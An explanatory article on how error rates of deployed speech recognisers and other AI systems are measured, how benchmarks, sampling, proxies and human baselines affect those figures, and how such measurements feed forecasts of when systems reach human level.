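# Error rates of deployed AI systems over time, and forecasting when they reach human level

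## Error rates, deployed systems and what "human level" means

An error rate is the number of errors a system makes divided by the number of chances it had to make one. A speech recogniser, the software that turns talk into text, has one chance per spoken word. A face recognition system has one each time it compares two photographs. Driving systems have no equivalent unit, so developers count events per mile. All of these systems are deployed, meaning that people outside the laboratory use them every day, and have been for long enough that researchers can compare measurements from different years. The best speech recognisers of 2005 got 20–30% of words wrong, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), against about 4.4% for the best today on a public collection of tests.

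A series like that can be used to forecast when a system will reach human level, if we assume that its error rate falls by the same proportion every year. The forecast needs the human error rate on the same job and the halving time, which is the time the system's error rate takes to fall by half. Going from 25% in 2005 to 4.4% in 2026 takes about two and a half halvings, so the halving time is a little over eight years. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different recordings.

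By one common measure, speech recognisers have already reached human level. A single human transcriber typically gets about one word in twenty wrong, as the Microsoft scientist Piyush Behre wrote in KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics*, and in 2016 other Microsoft researchers announced parity with people on telephone conversations. But *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used recognisers on spontaneous English conversation and reported an average error rate of 19.9%. These results can all be right because they involve different recordings, systems and standards of comparison.

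### Counting word errors

The usual measure for speech is the word error rate, or WER:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the reference, the transcript that the scorer treats as correct. S is the number of words the recogniser replaced (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions) and I the number it added (insertions). To count these errors, a program lines up the output with the reference and finds the smallest number of such edits that turns one into the other (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook).

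Take a speaker who says "turn the kitchen lights off at nine", and a recogniser that produces "turn the chicken lights off nine please".

| Reference | turn | the | kitchen | lights | off | at | nine | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | turn | the | chicken | lights | off | | nine | please |
| Error | | | S | | | D | | I |

One substitution, one deletion and one insertion in seven reference words give 3/7, or 43%. (Three substitutions would also do it, with "nine" standing for "at" and "please" for "nine". The total is three either way, and only the total enters the formula.)

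WER can exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly the share of words the machine got wrong. Substitutions and deletions together can't outnumber the reference words, but there is no limit on insertions. If somebody says "stop" and the system outputs "stop it right there", three insertions against one reference word give a WER of 300%. When Tay and colleagues put short gaps of steady noise between stretches of conversational speech, the average error rate of the seven recognisers rose to about 139% in Japanese and 141% in Korean. For these languages they used the same formula but counted characters instead of words. Rates that high are possible only if the systems inserted a lot of text that nobody said.

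Scorers also have to decide what counts as a difference. Most ignore capitals, punctuation and fillers such as "um", and treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same. Behre gives an example of an alarm request transcribed in two formats with the same mistakes. The error rate is 33.3% when the transcript is written out as spoken words, but 42.9% when the time is written as "8:35 AM" and the full stop is counted as a separate item. He adds that recognisers that had matched people on plain WER fell behind them again when the scoring included formatting. Spelling can also affect the error rate. *Voice of India* (2026), a benchmark of unscripted telephone calls in Indian languages, accepts several spellings of a word because allowing only one exaggerates the errors.

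A more basic weakness is that WER gives every word the same weight. In the example above, the stray "please" does no harm, but "chicken" may well leave the lights on. Awni Hannun, a speech researcher, made the point in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) with the phrase "let's meet up Tuesday". Dropping "up" keeps the meaning and changing "Tuesday" to "today" gives the wrong day for the meeting, yet each counts as one word error. WER also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) points out that if somebody dictates eleven sentences and the WER is 9%, the mistakes may be single words scattered evenly through the text, or the recogniser may have dropped an entire sentence and got everything else right.

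Users usually notice whether a system did what they asked. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021) reports that on Google Assistant, a word error rate of 15% corresponded to a success rate of around 80% for home-automation commands, or a task failure rate of about 20%. A forecast has to use one of these error rates throughout, because halving one would not necessarily halve the other.

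### How a recogniser turns sound into words

A recogniser first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, typically one every hundredth of a second, and measures the energy at different pitches in each. Older systems then combined three components. An acoustic model scored how well the slices fitted each speech sound, a pronunciation model linked sounds to spellings, and a language model, built from large amounts of text, scored how probable a string of words was. The software searched for the words that maximised P(sound given words) × P(words). "Kitchen" and "chicken" sound similar, but "kitchen lights" is far more common in text than "chicken lights", so the second factor would often decide between them. Neural networks began to outperform the older statistical acoustic models around 2012, and later a single network replaced the whole chain. In one common design, an encoder converts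 the slices into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, computing each piece from the encoded sound and the text so far. OpenAI built its recogniser Whisper this way and trained it on 680,000 hours of audio. About a third of the open models in the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of recognisers, derive from Whisper. A characteristic fault of this design is that when the sound is noisy or breaks off, the decoder can keep producing fluent text that has no basis in the recording. Tay and colleagues found that their seven systems often did this.

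### Laboratory, product and production figures

People quote three different numbers as "the error rate of speech recognition". The laboratory figure is the lowest error rate published on a benchmark, a fixed test set used to compare systems. The product figure is the error rate of a system on the market, measured on that same benchmark. The production error rate is the system's error rate on input from real users.

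In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three commercial speech recognisers on two old benchmarks of American telephone speech and on 50 real call-centre conversations. The benchmarks were Switchboard, which has strangers talking about set topics, and CallHome, which has mostly friends and relatives talking.

| | Switchboard | CallHome | Call-centre calls |
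|---|---|---|---|
| Best published result | 5% | 9% | |
| Three commercial products | 10.2–11.6% | 15.9–18.6% | 16.5–19.2% |

On both benchmarks, the products made nearly twice as many errors as the best published systems, or more. Szymański and colleagues give two likely reasons. Researchers usually give their systems recordings already split into stretches of speech, whereas the products had to find the speech in five-minute chunks. Researchers also tune the language model to the benchmark, while a product has to serve everybody. Cost and speed also contribute to the gap. Hannun gives the example of ensembles, in which several models vote on the output. They remove 1% or 2% of the errors but need two to eight times the computation, so companies rarely ship them.

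Error rates on real calls were six to eight percentage points higher than on Switchboard, but less than one point higher than on CallHome. A benchmark that resembles the users' speech can evidently come close to the production figure, but the famous benchmarks often don't resemble it. Error rates also depended on the subject of the call. One product got 13.7% of words wrong on calls to an insurer and 21% on calls about travel bookings, so its production error rate would depend on its traffic mix, the shares of easy and hard inputs it receives, and could rise in a year when the software didn't change. This evidence is limited because the sample is small and, for legal reasons, the researchers could release neither the recordings nor the names of the products.

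The error rates in that table are six years old. Recognisers have improved since, but their error rates still vary widely. *AA-WER v2.0* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the best product, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, at 2.3% in February 2026. Half of that score comes from scripted prompts that volunteers read aloud. The seven systems that Tay and colleagues tested averaged 4.1% on read English, about a fifth of their rate on conversation. Error rates are higher still on short utterances with no context. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on street names spoken by people in the United States, and the models got 44% of them wrong on average.

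A second problem with benchmarks is that their references contain mistakes. The reference transcripts for VoxPopuli, a widely used set of recordings from the European Parliament, tend to leave out the "thank you, Mr President" with which speakers begin. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 3% of VoxPopuli's reference words are wrong. A recogniser that wrote down exactly what the speakers said would therefore score about 3%, and could go lower only by reproducing the mistakes. This is an error floor, a level below which a measured error rate cannot fall because the references are faulty or the inputs ambiguous. When Artificial Analysis corrected the references, the average WER dropped by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli, close to that estimate, and by 5.6 on a set of company earnings calls. A forecasting curve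 that falls smoothly to zero will give dates that are too early for any target near the floor.

Some models do reproduce the mistakes. Lebryk and colleagues at the voice company Hume AI examined 11 open models and found that the six with the best VoxPopuli scores also output the faulty wording most often, at 18–30% of the places where the reference transcript contradicted the audio. Models with a WER of 6.5% or more did so at 10% of those places or fewer. Part of the gain at the top of that table therefore comes from matching the test's mistakes. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes one response, private test sets that developers cannot tune for, though the default ranking still leaves them out.

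Error rates in production are hard to measure directly because nobody carefully transcribes what millions of people say to their phones. Google has occasionally published error rates for its own recogniser, but most companies publish nothing comparable. Companies can easily record a proxy, something in normal use that stands in for errors. For voice search it might be whether the user clicks on a result, for dictation how much the user edits afterwards, and for a driving system how often the driver takes over.

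### Which humans?

The human-level error rate that a forecast targets is just as hard to define. *Machine Learning Yearning*, Andrew Ng's guide for engineers, gives a hypothetical example, with invented error rates, of diagnosing illness from X-ray images. A person with only basic training gets 15% of the images wrong, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who debate each image 2%. Any of these rates could fairly be called "human level".

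How much this matters for a date is easy to compute. If a system's error rate is E today and its halving time is H, it reaches a target rate T after H × log₂(E/T) years. Start at 20%, with a halving time of three years:

| Meaning of "human level" | Target | Years until the system reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Person with basic training | 15% | 1.2 |
| Junior doctor | 10% | 3 |
| Experienced doctor | 5% | 6 |
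| Team of doctors | 2% | 10 |

The first and last rows are 2.9 halvings apart, whatever error rate the system starts from. That gap is nearly nine years here, and would be more than twenty with the eight-year halving time from the rough speech calculation. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020) gives a real example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where classifiers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and another 3 to pass a trained one.

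The right target depends on the purpose. Ng's lecture *Understanding human level performance* uses human error to estimate the lowest error that any system could achieve, which requires the error rate of the best available people. A clinic that cannot hire an experienced radiologist may reasonably use the junior doctor's 10% error rate as its target.

In speech transcription, several people listen to a recording repeatedly and correct the transcript until they agree, and their consensus becomes the reference. The group's own error rate is zero by construction, so no machine can beat the group on that test, and the most demanding target is unavailable. Behre's figure of one word in twenty is a new transcriber's error rate against that reference. "Human level" in speech has therefore nearly always meant the error rate of one person working alone. That rate is a human baseline, which is the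 error rate of stated people doing the same task under stated conditions. Human parity is the finding that a system's error rate is no higher than the baseline, within a stated margin.

A forecaster who wants a date therefore has to measure the system, preferably on its users' inputs, and measure people on the same task. The forecaster then has to collect comparable past error rates and find out what brought them down, because the trend will continue only as long as its causes do. Only then is it worth fitting a curve and reading off a date. How earlier extrapolations turned out gives some idea of how far to trust that date. When the date comes, a separate test is needed to establish whether the system has matched people.

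## How to measure the error rate of a system in use

To measure a production error rate directly, a company takes a random sample of its users' speech, pays people to transcribe it, and compares their transcripts with what the recogniser produced at the time. Small choices in the method, such as a new spelling rule or a different way of averaging, can easily change the measured rate by more than a year of progress does. With a halving time of eight years, a recogniser with a 5% WER improves by about 0.4 percentage points a year.

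### Drawing the sample

A company can average errors over words or over requests, and the results differ. Suppose a two-word command has one error and a 98-word dictation has two. Pooling the words gives 3 errors in 100, a WER of 3%. Averaging the two recordings' rates (50% and 2%) gives 26%. A company whose customers mostly give short commands may reasonably prefer the average per request, but it has to use the same method every year. Public rankings involve the same choice. For its private test sets, Hugging Face averages the results for each of two data suppliers, then averages those two figures, so ten hours of recordings from Appen count as much as nearly twenty from DataoceanAI.

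The company also has to decide whether to leave out recordings that contain only a background television or speech nobody can make out. Recognisers probably do badly on unclear speech, so leaving it out lowers the measured error rate, and leaving out more of it over time would make the system seem to improve. If the company may review recordings only from users who consented, the sample may not represent users as a whole.

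A simple random sample will contain few speakers from any small group. The company can take extra recordings from that group, measure its error rate separately, and weight each group's rate by its share of real traffic. If children speak 2% of the words, their error rate gets a weight of 0.02 in the overall rate, however many of them are in the sample.

### References and normalisation

A transcriber who listens once will miss words that a second listener would catch, and each of these mistakes counts against the recogniser. Having transcribers correct the recogniser's own draft is cheaper, but they are likely to miss some of its errors. The measured error rate is then too low, and the recogniser gets an unfair advantage over others scored against the same reference transcripts.

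Lebryk and colleagues looked for mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, by running four recognisers from different developers and flagging every place where all four contradicted the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 suspected mistakes in 40% of the clips. On a subset that people had corrected by hand, 93% of the flagged changes matched the human corrections. With this method, transcribers need to listen again only at the flagged places, but they will miss any mistake that even one of the four models shares with the reference.

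Before scoring, a program called a normaliser rewrites the reference and the output in a common form. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* normaliser, for example, converts words to American spelling, so "colour" matches "color". QCRI's *ASR Leaderboard*, a ranking for Arabic and English, replaces most punctuation with spaces but keeps a full stop or comma between two digits. Otherwise, "3.5" would become two items, "3" and "5". Harmless differences count as errors if the normaliser leaves them in, but a normaliser that removes too much hides real errors. If it deleted every full stop, "1.5 milligrams" would match "15 milligrams".

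Companies sometimes change these rules. A company that has kept its old recordings, references and raw output can rescore the earlier years under the new rules. Otherwise the series will contain a jump that has nothing to do with the recogniser.

### Sampling error

The standard error is the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the rate in all the traffic. For an error rate p measured on N words, the simplest formula is

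SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For a word error rate of 5% measured on 20,000 words, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20,000) = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 4.7% to 5.3%.

The formula assumes that errors on different words are independent, but errors cluster by speaker. The system will make many errors on someone with a bad microphone or an unfamiliar accent, and the two-hundredth word from that person adds little new information. If each speaker contributes m words and errors on the same speaker's words have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 speakers and 200 words from each, a correlation of only 0.015 roughly quadruples the variance. The standard error doubles to 0.31 points, and the interval now runs from 4.4% to 5.6%.

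Suppose a fresh sample of the same size gives 4.7% a year later. Both samples contain chance error, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.31² + 0.30²) = 0.43 points. That is larger than the 0.3-point fall, so the company can't tell whether the system improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, it would need about 320,000 words each year. It would do better to record more people and take fewer words from each. With ten words from each of 2,000 speakers, a sample of 20,000 words would have a standard error of about 0.16 points, almost as low as the simple formula gives.

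A fourfold increase in variance is realistic. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared two versions of a Facebook recogniser on everyday conversations and on recorded meetings. Allowing for clustering raised the standard error of the difference from 0.074 to 0.116 points on the conversations and from 0.067 to 0.153 points on the meetings, which multiplied the variance by about 2.5 and 5 respectively.

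Their method needs no formula for the correlation. They group the recordings into blocks, such as everything one speaker said in one meeting, and draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original data. They compute the result for this sample, then repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the 95% interval. In simulations with strong correlation inside blocks of 30 utterances, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true difference only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for the block method. If the blocks aren't marked in the data, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a version that estimates them first.

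A company that still has last year's software can run both versions on the same recordings, which cancels out much of the variation between speakers. Liu and Peng's figures come from such comparisons. Even with this method and nearly 190,000 words of meetings, they could only just have detected a fall of 0.3 points in the error rate.

### When the traffic changes

A comparison on the same recordings shows whether the software improved. The production error rate can still go up if the traffic mix shifts towards harder inputs, as in this invented example with two measurements a year apart:

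| | Share of words, before | WER, before | Share of words, after | WER, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs | 80% | 3% | 60% | 2.5% |
| Hard inputs | 20% | 15% | 40% | 12% |
| All inputs | | 5.4% | | 6.3% |

The totals are 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4 and 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.3. The system improved on both easy and hard inputs, but its overall error rate rose by 0.9 percentage points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It may be quite common in successful products, since people who had given up on dictating in the car will try again when they hear that the recogniser has improved.

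The usual remedy is to hold the traffic mix fixed. With the old mix, the new system would have an error rate of 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.4%, down from 5.4%, which corresponds to a halving time of 3.4 years. With the new mix in both years, the rate falls from 7.8% to 6.3%, and the halving time is 3.2 years. The raw error rate rises, so it has no halving time. The fixed-mix series is the one to extrapolate if we want to know how fast the technology is improving. But users experience the raw error rate, and forecasting it also requires forecasting the mix.

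This only works if the categories stay the same. If a company sorts inputs by the recogniser's own confidence, the "hard" category changes with every release. Device, language, task and background noise are safer categories because they don't depend on the recogniser.

### Proxies and how they drift

Careful transcription of 320,000 words a year is expensive. Proxies such as users' corrections cost almost nothing to collect, but they depend on people's behaviour as well as the error rate. If the error rate is E and users correct a share r of the errors, the logs will contain about E × r corrections per word. Suppose E stays at 5% while r drops from 20% to 15% over a year, perhaps because more people send messages without rereading them. Corrections then fall from 1 to 0.75 per hundred words. Anyone who took this for a fall in errors would wrongly calculate that the error rate was halving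 about every 2.4 years.

| Proxy | Why it might fall with no change in errors | Why it might rise with no change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections by the user | People stop rereading | A new button makes correcting easier |
| Repeated requests | Frustrated users give up after one try | People repeat themselves because the reply was slow |
| Editing time | Editors get better tools or accept rougher text | Customers send harder material |
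| Complaints | Unhappy users have left, or have got used to the errors | The company adds a complaint form |

A well-known forecast for machine translation uses Time to Edit, the time a person spends editing the machine's translation, as a proxy for its error rate. Editing time also depends on the editor, just as how often a driver takes over from a driving system depends partly on how nervous the driver is.

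Improving the recogniser may change r. Users have less reason to check fluent text, so they may well notice a smaller share of the errors as the output reads better, and the proxy would then fall faster than the true error rate. A company can correct for this by transcribing a small random sample every year, calculating r from it, and dividing the proxy by r. The calibrated proxy is useful between the yearly measurements, for example to notice that an update has broken something.

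### What public scores leave out

Outsiders rarely have access to users' recordings, so they mostly rely on benchmarks. In August 2026 Lebryk and colleagues published the most detailed evidence so far that developers' models have become fitted to the benchmarks. They counted how often 11 open models reproduced errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. They also silenced numbers in the recordings, which a recogniser should then rarely get right. On LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook readings, some of the strongest models still wrote the exact number in 30–40% of cases. Another test used spellings that sound the same, such as "any one" and "anyone", which both appear in LibriSpeech's references. A model that chose between them at random would not match the references more than half the time for both spellings, but eight of the 11 models did.

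Some of this might be good guessing from the rest of the sentence, so the researchers had computer voices read the same words. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a summary by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird written with Hugging Face, gives the results for one clip in which the reference transcript wrongly omits the speaker's opening "thank you".

| Voice reading the sentence | Models that left out "thank you" (of 11) |
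|---|---|
| Original recording | 6 |
| Clone of the same speaker | 5 |
| Clone of a parliamentary speaker recorded after the models' training | 1 |
| Generic computer voice | 0 |

The sentence was the same each time, so the models must have been responding to the sound of the recording. The behaviour returned when the researchers added eight seconds of VoxPopuli audio to the end of clips in cloned new voices. Five models then reproduced faulty references 4 to 10 percentage points more often than when the added audio was ordinary conversation.

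About 3% of the reference words are wrong, and copying these mistakes lowers the WER of the six best-scoring models by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points. This is a small effect, but only about 0.7 points separate these six from the other five. A forecaster who took the best score each year could easily mistake a gain of this size for a year or two of progress. Lebryk and colleagues don't know how the models came to fit the mistakes. In the version of VoxPopuli that Hugging Face distributes, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but this doesn't seem to be the reason, since the six models reproduced mistakes at least as often for the other speakers.

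In May 2026, Hugging Face added 11 private test sets to the *Open ASR Leaderboard*. They contain about 30 hours of read and conversational English in American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. Hugging Face publishes only averages over several sets, so that developers cannot tune for one accent or supplier. But a speech researcher commented under the announcement that the two suppliers of the test sets also sell training data to speech companies, and Hugging Face accepts that a model trained on similar recordings could have an advantage.

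The new sets also broaden the range of speakers. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) had pointed out that North American and British English dominate the leaderboard's public recordings. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes the addition of Indian English and Hindi, with 4,888 speakers, none of whom appear in both the public and private parts. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) describes two more varieties added in November.

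It is not clear how much secrecy helps. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for language models and found that private ones were about as saturated as public ones. By saturated they mean that the leading models' scores are too close together to tell apart. They divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by its standard error to get a ratio R, and then compute an index

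S = exp(−R²)

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The saturated share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five, although this trend was not statistically significant.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. Saturation is also a different problem from fitting, since a private test may saturate because all the leading models have become good at the task, and their scores are then correct. So the result doesn't contradict Lebryk and colleagues, who found that scores on public recordings were too good.

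The claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated also depends on how the standard error is computed. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test questions instead of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The ordinary standard error of the gap is 0.44 points, so the two models clearly differ and S is practically zero. With the square root, the standard error is 4.4 points and S is 0.81, which counts as high saturation. When they used the full number of questions as a check, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

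A hidden test scored by word error rate (WER) still counts every word equally. On December 2, 2026, Hugging Face added a test that focuses on the words that matter most to a voice agent. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 recordings of workplace English containing 1,482 values such as phone numbers, file paths and email addresses. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper got 87.3% of the values right (188 wrong) and Parakeet got 78.8% right (314 wrong).

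Treating the values as independent, the standard error of that 8.5-point difference is about 1.4 points. Several values come from the same recording, so the true error may be larger, but the difference would still be about three times the standard error if we doubled it, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A language model judges whether each value can be recovered from the transcript, and it will make some mistakes. Hugging Face always uses the same version of this model and has published the scoring code, so later results should at least be comparable with these. Anyone forecasting when voice agents will take down account numbers as reliably as people do should use a series like this one, because two systems with the same WER can score very differently on it.

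### Differences between groups of speakers

*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), the best-known measurement of unequal error rates, tested five commercial recognisers and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now out of date, but large gaps remain. Among recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, newer ones did not reliably narrow the gap between mainstream American English and other accents, and some did much worse on minority accents than their predecessors.

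*Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* (Wetstone, 2026) reports tests from mid-2025 of a mid-sized Whisper model and a version that other researchers had retrained on children's speech. Word error rates ranged from 13–17% for pupils in grades 3–5 to 70–76% for toddlers and preschoolers. In one set of recordings, 40 children aged three to five told stories, and 20 of them spoke African American English. Whisper's word error rate was 73% for those 20 and 55% for the others. The retrained version's rates were 66% and 49%.

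Groups of 20 are small, so the measured gap is imprecise. If the standard deviation of individual children's error rates is 20 points (a guess), the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 6 points. A gap of 17 or 18 points is then unlikely to be chance, but the true gap could be from about 5 to 30 points.

Newer models transcribe children's speech much more accurately. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes an open model from 2026, trained on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. On recordings held out from training, its WER was 31% at ages 3–4, 11% at 5–7, 10% at 8–11 and 5% from age 12. The youngest group's error rate is still about six times the oldest group's. These rates aren't comparable with Wetstone's because the recordings differ. But in the competition that preceded the model, which used the same test for all entries, the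 best entries made half as many errors as earlier open models for children.

Such gaps affect forecasts even if the traffic mix stays the same. Suppose that 90% of the words come from speakers with a 5% error rate and 10% from speakers with a 20% error rate, for an overall rate of 6.5%. If the developers halve the majority's error rate and the minority's stays the same, the overall rate falls by about a third, to 4.25%. Halving the majority's rate again cuts the overall rate by only about a quarter, to 3.1%, and it cannot fall below 2% unless the minority's rate also improves. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the early overall rates and assumed a constant halving time would predict human level too soon.

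## How to measure the human error rate

Researchers measure the human error rate by having people transcribe the same recordings as the speech recogniser and scoring both sets of transcripts against the same reference transcript. The result depends on who the people are, how much time they have and who made the reference. Published human error rates for Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls between strangers, range from 4% to 13%.

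Most of these figures come from a test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compiled in 2000. It contains 20 Switchboard calls and 20 calls between friends and relatives from CallHome. Each set has a little over 21,000 words. By 2016 the best speech recognisers had error rates so close to people's on this test that a difference of one percentage point in the human rate could determine whether a machine had reached human level.

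### Where the 4% came from

For nearly twenty years, researchers cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared people with machines on several collections of recordings, and gave error rates on Switchboard of 4% for people and 43% for a good recogniser of the time. Microsoft researchers later looked for the origin of the 4% and found only a reference to a "personal communication".

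In the method Lippmann describes, court reporters and temporary employees typed out the calls. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 of the words by listening repeatedly to both sides of each call, examining the sound wave and voting on the hardest passages. On average, the typists got 4% of the words wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure people, but Lippmann cites no publication that gives the scoring rules or the differences between typists, so nobody can repeat it exactly. This hardly mattered while machines got 43% of words wrong, since that would have been about seven times the human rate even if the true rate had been 6%.

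### Ordinary professional work

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared the error rates of people and a machine on the NIST test. A commercial vendor transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week, with one person typing out the speech from scratch and a second listening and correcting mistakes. One week the researchers added the test recordings to the vendor's work without telling the transcribers, who therefore had no reason to take extra care. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's recogniser. The researchers announced human parity, although gaps this small mean little without a statistical test.

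The transcribers and the recogniser heard the same single sentences or fragments from one side of the call. This made it easier to tell the speakers apart, but neither could use the rest of the conversation to work out an unclear word. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, accept that this may have deprived the transcribers of an advantage. But they also adjusted the format of the human transcripts by trial and error to remove systematic differences from the reference, which helped the transcribers.

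The 5.9% is therefore the error rate of ordinary professionals working at their normal speed with little context. This is the right number for a company deciding whether to replace such a vendor with software, but people who take more care can make fewer errors.

The human rate is also imprecise because it comes from a small sample of speakers. Stolcke and Droppo report that the transcribers' error rates varied across speakers with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points on Switchboard and 7.0 on CallHome. Each half of the test has about 40 speakers, so the standard error of the average is 3.4/√40 = 0.5 points on Switchboard and 7.0/√40 = 1.1 points on CallHome. A different set of callers could have changed the human rate by a point on Switchboard and by two on CallHome.

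### Careful work

Researchers at IBM thought 5.9% looked high next to the old 4%, so they had the transcription company Appen repeat the test (Saon, Kurata et al., 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). Appen chose four native speakers of American English for the quality of their past work and taught them the official transcription conventions. Three of them transcribed all the calls independently, listening to everything three or four times and taking 12–14 hours for each hour of speech. The fourth, a senior transcriber, then checked each transcript, listening once or twice more.

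| | Switchboard, before checking | Switchboard, after checking | CallHome, before checking | CallHome, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

Saon and colleagues at IBM based their human baseline on the most accurate transcriber's checked transcripts, which had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Their recogniser's error rates were 5.5% and 10.3%, so they concluded that it had not reached human level on either. It would have beaten people on both if they had used Microsoft's baseline.

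The two baselines differ most on CallHome. As the table shows, even the least accurate of IBM's three transcribers had an error rate of 8.7% there before any checking, compared with 11.3% for Microsoft's vendor. Better checking and picking the best person can therefore account for less than half of the difference. IBM's best transcriber left out far fewer words, and Stolcke and Droppo suggest this may be because Appen's transcribers could hear the entire conversation, which they learned from the IBM team. This would help most with friends and relatives, who mention people and events an outsider doesn't know. On Switchboard, where strangers talk about a set topic, IBM's best transcriber did slightly worse before checking than Microsoft's vendor. But Appen's staff also had more time and better instructions, and knew their client was testing them, so we can't tell from these results how much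 the context contributed.

IBM also made the baseline harder to reach by using the best transcriber's error rate. The three checked transcripts have average error rates of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. IBM chose the best transcriber by scores on this same test, so some of that person's lead is probably luck.

Saon and colleagues also pointed out a flaw in the test. Of the 40 Switchboard speakers, 36 also appear in the recordings on which researchers train their recognisers, some in as many as eight conversations. A recogniser could have learned how these people talk, which would make its Switchboard error rate too low. Stolcke and Droppo checked this for Microsoft's system. Its error rate was 5.9% on the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% on the other four. The human transcribers, who had never heard any of the speakers, had a similar gap, with error rates of 6.0% and 7.7%, so the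 four new speakers were just harder to understand. With only four new speakers, the comparison could still miss a moderate advantage for the machine.

The human error rate to match on Switchboard had now dropped from 5.9% to 5.1%. In 2017 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had also reached 5.1%, partly because it now used the whole history of a conversation to predict the next words. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, the more cautiously titled journal version of the original paper, concludes that recognisers are "approximating human parity" when they have enough training data that matches the test.

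### How human and machine errors compare

Two transcripts with the same WER can contain different kinds of mistakes. Xiong and colleagues give this breakdown, in errors per hundred reference words. (The machine's totals are 0.1 points higher here than the rates they announced.)

| | Switchboard, machine | Switchboard, people | CallHome, machine | CallHome, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
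| Deletions | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Insertions | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All errors | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

People mostly leave words out, while the machine more often writes a wrong one. Xiong and colleagues suggest that transcribers may prefer to skip words they are unsure of, or may be working under time pressure. On CallHome, substitutions and insertions together put 7.9 wrong words per hundred in the machine's transcript and 4.8 in the human one. The machine's transcript therefore has about 65% more wrong words, even though the two overall error rates are nearly equal.

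In other respects the errors are very similar. Stolcke and Droppo found that people and the machine had trouble with the same speakers. The correlation between their error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, or 0.80 on CallHome after excluding two people who had only a small part in their calls. People and the machine also both made most of their mistakes on short, common words such as "I", "it", "and" and "a".

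The machine was much more likely than people to mistake a hesitation such as "uh", which signals that the speaker wants to go on talking, for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on. It made this mistake 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, compared with 4 and 5 times for people. These mistakes add only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

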